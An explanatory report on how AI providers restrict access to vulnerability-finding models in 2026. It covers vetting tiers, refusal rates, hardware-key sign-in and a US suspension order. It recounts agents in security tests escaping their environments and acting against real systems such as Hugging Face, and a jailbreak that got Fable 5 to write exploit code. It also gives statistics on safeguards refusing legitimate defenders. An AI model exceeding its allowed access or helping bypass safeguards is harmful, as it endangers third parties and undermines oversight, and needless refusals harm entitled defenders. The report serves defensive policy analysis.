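# Access controls for AI tools that can find security vulnerabilities

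## AI systems that find security flaws, and why access to them is restricted

Access controls are the rules and technical measures by which an organisation decides who may use a system and what each user may do with it. During 2026, AI companies began applying them to AI models that can search software for unknown security weaknesses and often write code to exploit them. Software makers use these models to find and fix their own mistakes, but criminals and hostile states could use them to break into systems. The company that runs a model (the provider) therefore reserves its most permissive versions for users it has vetted, and the organisation whose staff use the model (the customer organisation) also has its own controls to run.

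A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. An exploit is code or a series of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause an effect such as crashing a server. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed, though an attacker may already have found it. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability for which many users have not yet installed the fix.

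An agent is an AI model running in software that lets it take steps by itself. A tool call is a request from the model to do something outside itself, such as read a file or run a command. A plain chatbot can comment on code that a user pastes in, but an agent can also open the whole project, run the program, detect a failure and try something else.

### One hunt, from source code to confirmed vulnerability

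When Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described its method for finding security flaws with the model. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model works in a container, a sealed computing environment that holds the program and its source code and has no connection to the internet or to other machines. The researchers first ask the model to rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet might get a 5. The researchers then run many agents in parallel, starting with the most promising files, and give them different files so that they do not all report the same bug.

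An agent receives a one-paragraph instruction that amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, and runs the program to test the guess, repeating these steps as needed. It then either concludes that no bug exists or writes a report that includes a proof-of-concept exploit and the steps to reproduce it.

One of these runs found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The code that tracks which pieces of a transmission have arrived checked the end of each range of data but not the start. This bug was harmless by itself, but the agent found a second one further on, and together they would let an outsider crash the machine remotely. The run cost under $50, but that understates the cost of finding the bug, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The thousand runs on OpenBSD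 cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

When an agent reports a bug, a new agent judges whether it is real and interesting, which filters out faults that would affect only one user in a million. Professional human reviewers then check the most severe cases before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers. By April, these reviewers had examined 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

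Almost all of these searches ran without human help between the first instruction and the report. Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked a model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. Only the few people with the expertise used to be able to do this kind of work, but when a model supplies the expertise, the main remaining limit is access to the model.

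### The same words from a tester and a criminal

Suppose two people ask a model to find a way past the login page of a web application. One is a penetration tester, whom the application's owner pays to attack it and report the weaknesses. The other wants the customer records behind it. The tester has a contract, and the two will use the answer differently, but neither fact is in the text that reaches the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a simpler example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may lead to a repair or a break-in. Anyone can type "my" or claim to have written permission, so neither shows that the request is legitimate.

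Security work is dual-use in this strong sense, and a provider that judges by text alone must either turn away many honest testers or help some criminals. OpenAI, the provider of the GPT models, has measured how far its own models lean towards refusal. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reports how often different models completed a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login:

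| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard model | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue, the lower tier for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the upper tier | 95.0% |

These percentages count a request as completed if the model answered it instead of refusing, whether or not the answer would work. The models' ranking is much less clear on tests of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits on one benchmark, but the standard model beat it on an internal test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, and also did best on a harder exploit-building test under its usual limits. So the standard model already had much of the skill, but its refusals limited access to it. The upper tier mainly gives approved users permission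 to use that skill. The general term for this is reduced-safeguard access, which means the right to use a model with fewer refusals and blocks on security work.

Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests before they reach the model, but keeps the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. The figure rose only from 1.5% to 2.0% without the filters, so the trained refusals did nearly all the blocking on these requests.

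The software around the models is also dual-use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using agent software designed for red teaming, which means attacking an organisation with its consent to test its defences.

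### What the models could do by the end of 2026

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Within weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

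Totals like these depend on who rates the findings. In a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. By late May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities and 62.4% to deserve the high or critical rating. A reader might therefore discount a model's own count of serious vulnerabilities by about a third, which would still leave thousands in this scan.

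AI systems have improved faster at building exploits than at finding vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, turned Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the newer model did so 181 times. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers. The model built working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

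On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which testers can stage attacks safely. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the models to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and their goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

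*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. The range had automated protection on its machines but no staff or AI responding to alarms, one Windows security feature was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside evaluation, had found that the same model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. The Zero Energy results weaken that reassurance but do not quite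 overturn it, because nobody was defending the network.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which seriously limits how well the results forecast what the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the test conditions are close to those that matter for access controls, because an approved user of a reduced-safeguard model, or someone who steals that user's account, works without many of those safeguards. A run costs $168, which is too little to keep people out.

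Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access differently. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build complete attacks as a main reason. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November with safeguards on, and limits the more permissive versions of its models to approved customers.

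Both approaches have a drawback, which Anthropic concedes. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and most of them do not have access. Restrictions also don't stop every attacker. The NCSC attributes part of the autumn's attacks to cheap, capable open models that anyone can download, and to people who illegally resell access to closed models. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Access controls look more like a way to allow time for repairs than a permanent barrier, and the trade in resold access suggests that careful vetting achieves little if the vetted user's account is then passed to someone else.

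### Privileged access, with a database as the example

Zero Energy's target was an administrator's account because such an account gives privileged access, which lets its holder do things ordinary users cannot. In a hospital's patient database, for example, a receptionist's account opens one record at a time, while the database administrator's account can read, alter or delete every record and create new accounts.

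When the administrator logs in, the system first checks that they are who they claim to be, using a password, a physical key or both. This is called authentication. The system then applies authorisation rules, which set what the account may do. For example, they might let the administrator restructure the patient database but not open the payroll server. A thief with the administrator's password can get past authentication, but the authorisation rules determine how much damage the thief can do.

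Least privilege is the principle that every person and program should have only the access their current task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. For example, an administrator should answer email from an ordinary account. Privileged-access management applies this principle to powerful accounts. It typically includes separate accounts for administrative work, stricter login checks, time limits, approval for the riskiest operations and a record of each session.

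Access to an AI model with reduced safeguards is also privileged access, but older practices for managing such access fit it only partly. A database administrator's power is limited to the database, whereas a model that finds vulnerabilities can be used against almost any software its user can give it. An administrator also types each command, while an agent fifteen hours into a task issues its own commands under the login of someone who may be asleep. Authentication at the start of the session shows only who started the agent.

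### Three things to protect, and who controls them

| What needs protection | Who mainly controls it | Main means of control |
|---|---|---|
| The model with reduced safeguards | Provider | Vetting, account security, monitoring, refusal settings |
| The tools and networks that the agent can reach | Customer organisation | Isolation, limits on scope, review of tool calls |
| The findings | Whoever ran the hunt, usually the customer organisation | Rules on storage, sharing and disclosure |

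The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse an applicant, watch for misuse or close an account. It can also adjust the model's behaviour for each user. For example, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. The customer organisation has a smaller role. It decides which of its staff get a login and keeps those logins safe.

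Vetting users does not address the second risk, which can arise even when every user is honest. AISI tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The testers were authorised to use the models, but the agents had too much access.

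Only the organisation that runs the agent can fix that, since it decides which machines and passwords the agent can reach. OpenAI advises customers to isolate the work from sensitive production systems and the open internet, to specify the scope (the systems and actions authorised for the task), and to monitor what the agent does. The provider still has some influence through the software it supplies. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode that reviews riskier actions before they run. In August the company was "strongly encouraging" Daybreak customers to use this mode, though it left the decision to them.

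Findings are the easiest of the three to overlook. A thief who steals a report with a working exploit can use it without an account or the model, and it stays useful until users install a patch. Patches come slowly. Of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by late May 2026, 75 had a patch. A customer organisation that scans its own code keeps the findings and decides who sees them, although the provider may also have a copy in its stored prompts and responses. When Anthropic scans open-source projects itself, no customer organisation is involved, so Anthropic has to guard the findings alone.

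## Who is admitted: identity checks, tiers and terms

A provider of a reduced-safeguard model first decides whom to admit, and in April 2026 the two main providers chose very differently. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme if they passed verification checks. Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview only to the few dozen organisations in Project Glasswing. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

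The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a three-tier programme that is open to applications and absorbed the Glasswing members. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Both companies ask for more proof as the permitted work gets more dangerous.

### OpenAI's Daybreak, from form to first request

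An organisation starts with an intake form that describes its security work and names the OpenAI account it will use. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the contact on the form to request a "Know Your Business" check, which establishes that the organisation exists and is what it claims to be. OpenAI then runs its own checks and decides whether the organisation qualifies for the lower tier (Blue), the upper tier (Red) or both, and buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

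After approval, an administrator at the customer organisation still has to switch Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. A Codex user who signs in through ChatGPT must also turn it on before making a request. Approved teams therefore do their ordinary work with Daybreak off, under the same safeguards as everyone else.

Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to a break-in or checking that a patch works. Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, and gives access to the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber needs its own additional approval, and OpenAI verifies the organisation's security setup before turning it on.

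The tiers also differ in which general-purpose models they loosen safeguards on. Blue users get reduced refusals only on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, which are no longer OpenAI's best models. On GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and both Astra models, Blue users get the same safeguards as the public, and only Red users get reduced safeguards. OpenAI is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

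Individuals apply through a separate route. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and a physical security key, and pass an identity check. They can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI notes that a few individuals may have Red as an exception. The programme is not open to some regions.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's applicants use an online portal and first choose whether to apply as a business or an individual. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual presents a physical photo identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The next steps depend on the tier.

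Defense Access covers roughly the same work as Daybreak Blue. The applicant describes that work and attests to some basic account security. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission, and applicants must show evidence of a professional record. An established testing firm needs one item from a short list, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of known flaws, for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these can show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certifications, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

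A company's own red team must also prove that the company has a wider security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. The team must name its leader, give a rough headcount and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. It must also show skill through certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews in two weeks, but high demand has slowed them.

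Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Even an applicant that runs a power grid must show that it has authority to test such systems and must list the work that Red Team Access still blocks. Anthropic reviews every application at this level together with the US government and sets no target time for these reviews. Its published rules do not specify whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise. OpenAI's onboarding guide describes no equivalent government review for Red.

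Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access to 25. Only people on the team named in the application may join, and every developer console administrator counts towards the limit. If an organisation exceeds the limit in the console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it complies again. A low limit leaves fewer accounts to steal and fewer people who could misuse one.

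| Tier | Who may apply | Main work allowed | What the applicant must show | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations, individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities and patches | Identity or business verification, defensive purpose | Staff whom the organisation enables, or one individual |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Stronger verification and separate approval | Approved staff |
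| Daybreak Red with GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Red | The same, with the newest specialised model | Approval for that model, verified security setup | Approved staff |
| Defense Access | Organisations, individuals | Similar to Daybreak Blue | Identity or business verification, description of work | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Similar to Daybreak Red | Professional record, staff background checks | 75 |
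| Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Authority to test such systems, review with the US government | 25 |

Anthropic publishes much more detailed evidence lists than OpenAI, which says it weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A detailed list helps honest firms prepare, but dishonest firms can also use it to work out what to forge. To reduce that risk, Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and it warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't do. The evidence for security controls is weaker. For background checks, for example, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own attestation that it carries them out.

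The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several grounds for refusal that no certificate can overcome, including the risk that someone diverts the capability or that a third party compels the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Former Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models.

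Customers can also buy these models through cloud companies, but the model's provider still decides who gets the reduced safeguards. An organisation that uses Claude through Google Cloud applies to Anthropic and links its Google project to the application. One that uses Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock still needs OpenAI's approval. It is unclear whether Google vets security users of its own Gemini models in a similar way.

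### What applicants sign

Organisations applying to OpenAI for access accept a contract, the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*. They promise that everything on their intake form is true and that they will report material changes. Giving false information is a material breach. Organisations may use the access only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only through their own staff.

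The strongest clause makes the customer responsible for all activity under its approved credentials, which are its organisation ID, API keys (the codes that let software use the model) and named user accounts. The customer must tell OpenAI immediately if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used them without permission or for an unapproved purpose. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks safety requires it.

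The customer also agrees to cover what OpenAI has to pay if someone uses the credentials in breach of the contract and a third party is harmed. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply to this indemnity. The wording is "any use", which on its face includes use by a thief. A government body is exempt if the law forbids it to agree to an indemnity. The term gives customers a financial reason to protect their accounts, though it will worry a small firm more than a bank.

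Further terms apply to government work. Contractors may use that access only to support the approved government mission. The terms also prohibit offensive operations, so an agency may not use the access to break into a foreign network.

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data. It also refuses any request with a stated malicious intent. That rule will stop only careless criminals, since few need to tell the model what they intend.

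Both companies restrict work for outside customers, because the provider has not vetted those customers. The restrictions affect the penetration tester in the earlier example, whose employer sells tests to other companies. Under Daybreak, staff may test a system their employer does not own if they have explicit authorisation. But OpenAI does not count "externally offered security services" as internal use, and it directs firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic would require the employer to hold one of the three tiers and then get a second approval for the service it sells. Anthropic's staff aim to decide on the second approval in about a week, and an officer of the applying company must sign off.

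Under Anthropic's managed-service approval, the approved company's staff operate the model and give clients only work they have reviewed. Anthropic also takes applications for defensive products that hide the model's raw output from customers, but it does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. A company that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

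### Does a verified identity predict lawful use?

Both programmes reasonably assume that people who prove who they are will mostly behave lawfully. Someone who has submitted a passport and signed a contract has more to lose than an anonymous user and is easier for the police to trace. A ban is also harder to evade when a new account needs a new identity. Requiring a professional record keeps out more potential abusers, because a criminal group would have to build or take over a plausible security firm.

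An identity check is weak evidence of what a person will do later. An honest tester may fall into debt and be tempted to misuse the tool, and accreditation is evidence of skill more than of honesty. People can avoid the check by buying resold accounts, a trade that Britain's NCSC has described. Anthropic is also concerned about compelled access, since a government can order an honest company to provide it.

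Knowing who the users were also did not prevent a breach in July 2026. OpenAI's own staff were testing models with reduced refusals when the models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The two programmes' published rules don't compare misuse among verified users with misuse among everyone else, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the checks work. OpenAI says on its application page that the checks cannot prevent all misuse, but it expects them to reduce the risk substantially. That seems about right. Verification makes it much easier to hold someone responsible afterwards and probably deters casual abuse, but a provider still needs to monitor approved users, which is why Anthropic requires data retention from most participants.

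Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. The notice gives neither the number of accounts nor the nature of the fault, but the removal suggests that OpenAI had approved some people without a valid check. Honest users among those removed lost a tool they had come to rely on. People who fail verification also have little recourse, because OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

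### Defenders left outside

The admission rules favour organisations that already have certificates, registrations and a security department. An independent researcher who finds serious vulnerabilities for a living cannot apply for Red Team Access and normally cannot get Daybreak Red. They can get Blue, but they face the same safeguards as the public on OpenAI's newest models. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software may not have time to meet the admission requirements.

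The providers reply that much everyday work needs no special access, and they have put money and staff into helping those without it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched free, regular scans of open-source projects with its strongest models, and began sending engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. In May, it had also loosened its secrecy rules to let Glasswing partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, Quartz reported.

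These measures help small defenders who want their software checked, but do much less for independent researchers, who want to run the model and choose the target themselves. Credits make access cheaper but do not change the tier. Anthropic's rules for small testing firms better address the objection, because two certified testers with a real client can qualify without an expensive company-wide certificate.

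A large, technically able company can be shut out too, as Hugging Face was when it investigated the July break-in. Its staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models through commercial services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

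Hugging Face did not yet know that the attacker was an OpenAI test. Once that was clear, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access. OpenAI's programme had been running since early in the year, and Anthropic had launched the first version of its own in April. Helton (2026) described running into the new blocks that month in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports an argument by Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way past the safeguards, which slightly overstates the gap.

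Kelley's complaint does hold for a company that has not enrolled before it is attacked. Daybreak Blue and Defense Access both now cover incident response, but even Anthropic's two-day target is slow when an intruder can move through several internal systems over a weekend, as this one did. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own machines before an incident, though it adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Security teams would be wise to prepare their own model and also apply to the providers' programmes before they are attacked.

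### The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government overrode Anthropic's choice of users by ordering it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

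The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Confirming that an applicant is a real security firm does not establish the citizenship of each person who logs in, and the public users of Fable 5 had not gone through the security programmes.

The government's letter gave no specific reason, so the public account of the government's motive comes largely from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

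Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because no leading company could release a new model under that standard. Anthropic also objected to the procedure, saying that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The first argument is fairly persuasive if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

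On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to what a Commerce Department letter called "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

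Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the government's concern about foreign users. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A customer with an international security team could otherwise suddenly lose access to a tool despite having done nothing wrong.

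### Open-weight models

Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. These models include Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the results in the Amazon report, and GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face turned to. No provider checks who is using them or can cut off their access. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that the restrictions on hosted models may therefore make everyone less safe. Defenders who use hosted models face blocks, while the latest Chinese open-weight models appear to have no such restrictions, and an attacker could probably train away any that exist.

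The usual reply is that hosted models are better at the most dangerous work. ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the July incident, tests whether models can turn 898 real vulnerabilities into exploits. In the results published in May, the top three models were all hosted. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times and GPT-5.4 54 times, while every other model succeeded fewer than 15 times. But by the end of June, Axios was reporting that Chinese open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, so the hosted models' lead may not last long.

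The strength of the reply depends on the task. When only a few hosted models can build a difficult exploit, vetting their users keeps that capability from most attackers for a while. When an open-weight model can already do the job, as with Hugging Face's log analysis, a block on the hosted model barely hinders an attacker and can delay a defender for hours in the middle of an incident. Anthropic has proposed a similar test for judging jailbreaks, based partly on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available.

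Under that test, providers would relax their admission rules for older capabilities as open-weight models catch up, and keep the strict checks for the newest ones. Daybreak already works roughly this way. Blue users get reduced refusals on older models, and only Red users get them on the latest ones. Anthropic instead offers its newest models in all three tiers, and the tier determines what kind of work they will do. This is better for independent researchers, who at least get the best model for defensive work, but it relies more on the safeguards to distinguish defence from attack.

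## Accounts, keys and sessions

A provider can recognise an approved customer only by an account or a key. Anyone who can use those credentials gets the reduced safeguards, including a thief who would have failed the identity check. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore set rules on who may hold credentials, how people sign in and when access ends.

If a tester joins the red team of a bank that already has approval for Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access, she still has no special access to either company's models on her first day.

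### Assigning the access

OpenAI's Daybreak starts switched off. The bank's workspace owner sets the default for all staff to off, then turns Daybreak on for a particular role and gives the tester that role. The change takes about ten minutes to apply.

Programs get access separately. OpenAI's customers divide their API use into projects, and OpenAI does not allow Daybreak on the default project, which often holds keys for unrelated experiments. The bank has to use another project, reserved for internal work, and only an owner of its whole API organisation can turn Daybreak on there. Each API key belongs to one project, so a key leaked from the bank's customer-service chatbot does not give access to Daybreak.

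Anthropic has a similar rule for its developer console, where an administrator assigns the special access to a workspace other than the default one. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns it to a custom role. On the smaller Team plan, if Anthropic approves a customer for Defense Access, every user gets it automatically, and the customer cannot restrict it to the security staff.

Each administrator also takes one of the 75 seats on Red Team Access, probably because an administrator could join the workspace at any time. If a bank has 70 testers and five administrators, adding a sixth administrator would suspend the special access in all its console workspaces. That could interrupt a test for an unrelated reason, but it gives the bank a strong incentive to keep few administrators.

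### Signing in with a physical key

A phishing site imitates a real login page and collects what the victim types. A six-digit code from a phone is weak protection, because the site can pass the code to the real service before it expires.

A hardware security key is a small device, often with a USB plug, that signs its owner in without a typed code. When the tester registers one with a website, the device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key inside, and sends the public key to the website to store. At each later sign-in, the website sends a random number, the tester touches the device, and the device signs the number with the private key. The website checks the signature with the public key.

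Tying each private key to a web address defeats phishing. The browser passes the site's address to the device, which uses only the key it created for that address. A lookalike site may fool the tester, but the device has no key for it, and the real site would reject a signature made for the false address.

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical key certified under FIDO2, the industry standard for this kind of sign-in. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager uses the same cryptography and also resists phishing, but it does not meet OpenAI's requirement. Many password managers copy passkeys between devices, so an intruder in the password manager may be able to take them, whereas nobody can copy the private key out of a qualifying device.

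OpenAI cannot see what device a user has plugged in, so it relies on attestation. During registration, the device sends a statement of its model, signed with a cryptographic key that the manufacturer installed. OpenAI checks this signature, which lets it reject software that imitates a hardware security key. OpenAI also currently uses attestation to exclude two device models made by TrustKey. Attestation does not identify the person using the device.

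Computers can provide attestation too. A laptop's security chip can sign a report on, for example, whether the laptop started with approved software. A service that checks the report can turn away an unknown machine even if the sign-in is correct. Anthropic requires Red Team Access users to work on devices their organisation controls, and Specialized Access also requires managed devices with malware protection. But Anthropic asks the organisation to "attest" to this by promising it, which is weaker evidence than a chip's signature.

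The security of the tester's laptop matters because a hardware key protects only the sign-in. After sign-in, the website gives the browser a session token, usually a cookie, so that the tester does not have to touch the key for every page. Malware on the laptop can copy that token, allowing a thief to continue the session from elsewhere without the key.

OpenAI has different sign-in rules for organisations and individuals. Daybreak Red customers must enforce single sign-on, so staff sign in through their employer's identity system. OpenAI's onboarding guide does not also require hardware keys, so sign-in strength depends on the employer. A freelance researcher with Blue may therefore face a stricter published sign-in rule than a bank's tester with Red. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its two upper tiers and will extend this to Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

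A thief who cannot get past the sign-in may try the recovery process, for example by phoning support and posing as the owner. OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the password or add a sign-in method for individuals under these rules. A user who has lost every sign-in method must enter a recovery key saved earlier and then wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice an impostor. Without a recovery key, the user may lose the account permanently. Registering a second physical key could help users who expect to need the model during a break-in avoid the wait.

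### Turning it on for a task

After signing in, the tester still has to switch on Daybreak in Codex. A program that uses OpenAI's Responses API has to specify its access level in each request, in a field that takes one of three values, for Blue, Red or standard safeguards. With at least one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, requests that omit the field get standard safeguards.

These steps mainly prevent accidents. If a colleague uses the red team's key for an ordinary coding job, the normal safeguards stay in place unless the colleague asks for reduced ones. Someone who steals the key can still get reduced safeguards by filling in the same field the tester uses.

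IP allowlisting protects better against key theft. The customer gives OpenAI a list of internet addresses, and OpenAI rejects requests from any other address, even with a valid key. OpenAI requires this by default for API use of GPT-6 Cyber. A thief who finds the key in a leaked file must also get into the bank's network, or into whatever service sends the bank's requests. The list doesn't stop a thief who gets inside, and it is less useful if the bank routes all its staff through the same address.

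Privileged-access systems often have a timer that automatically removes an administrator's extra rights after, say, two hours. OpenAI's instructions describe a switch without a timer. The bank can approximate a timer by giving the tester her role at the start of an engagement and removing it at the end. Because each change has a ten-minute delay, this is practical for a week-long test but tedious for a single question.

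### Renewing keys and tokens

A program sends its API key with every request, and the service normally accepts the key from anyone who sends it. Developers store keys in configuration files, share them with colleagues and sometimes publish them with their code by mistake. A key with no expiry date works until someone cancels it, so a thief who finds one in a two-year-old backup may still be able to use it.

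Workload identity federation avoids storing such a key. Suppose the bank runs a nightly code scan on a cloud server. The cloud company gives the job a signed statement that identifies it, and the job sends the statement to the AI provider. The provider checks the signature, then checks the statement against a rule written by the bank's administrator, such as one allowing access only to the nightly scan. If both checks succeed, the provider returns a token that works for a short time, perhaps an hour. The job repeats the exchange when it needs another token.

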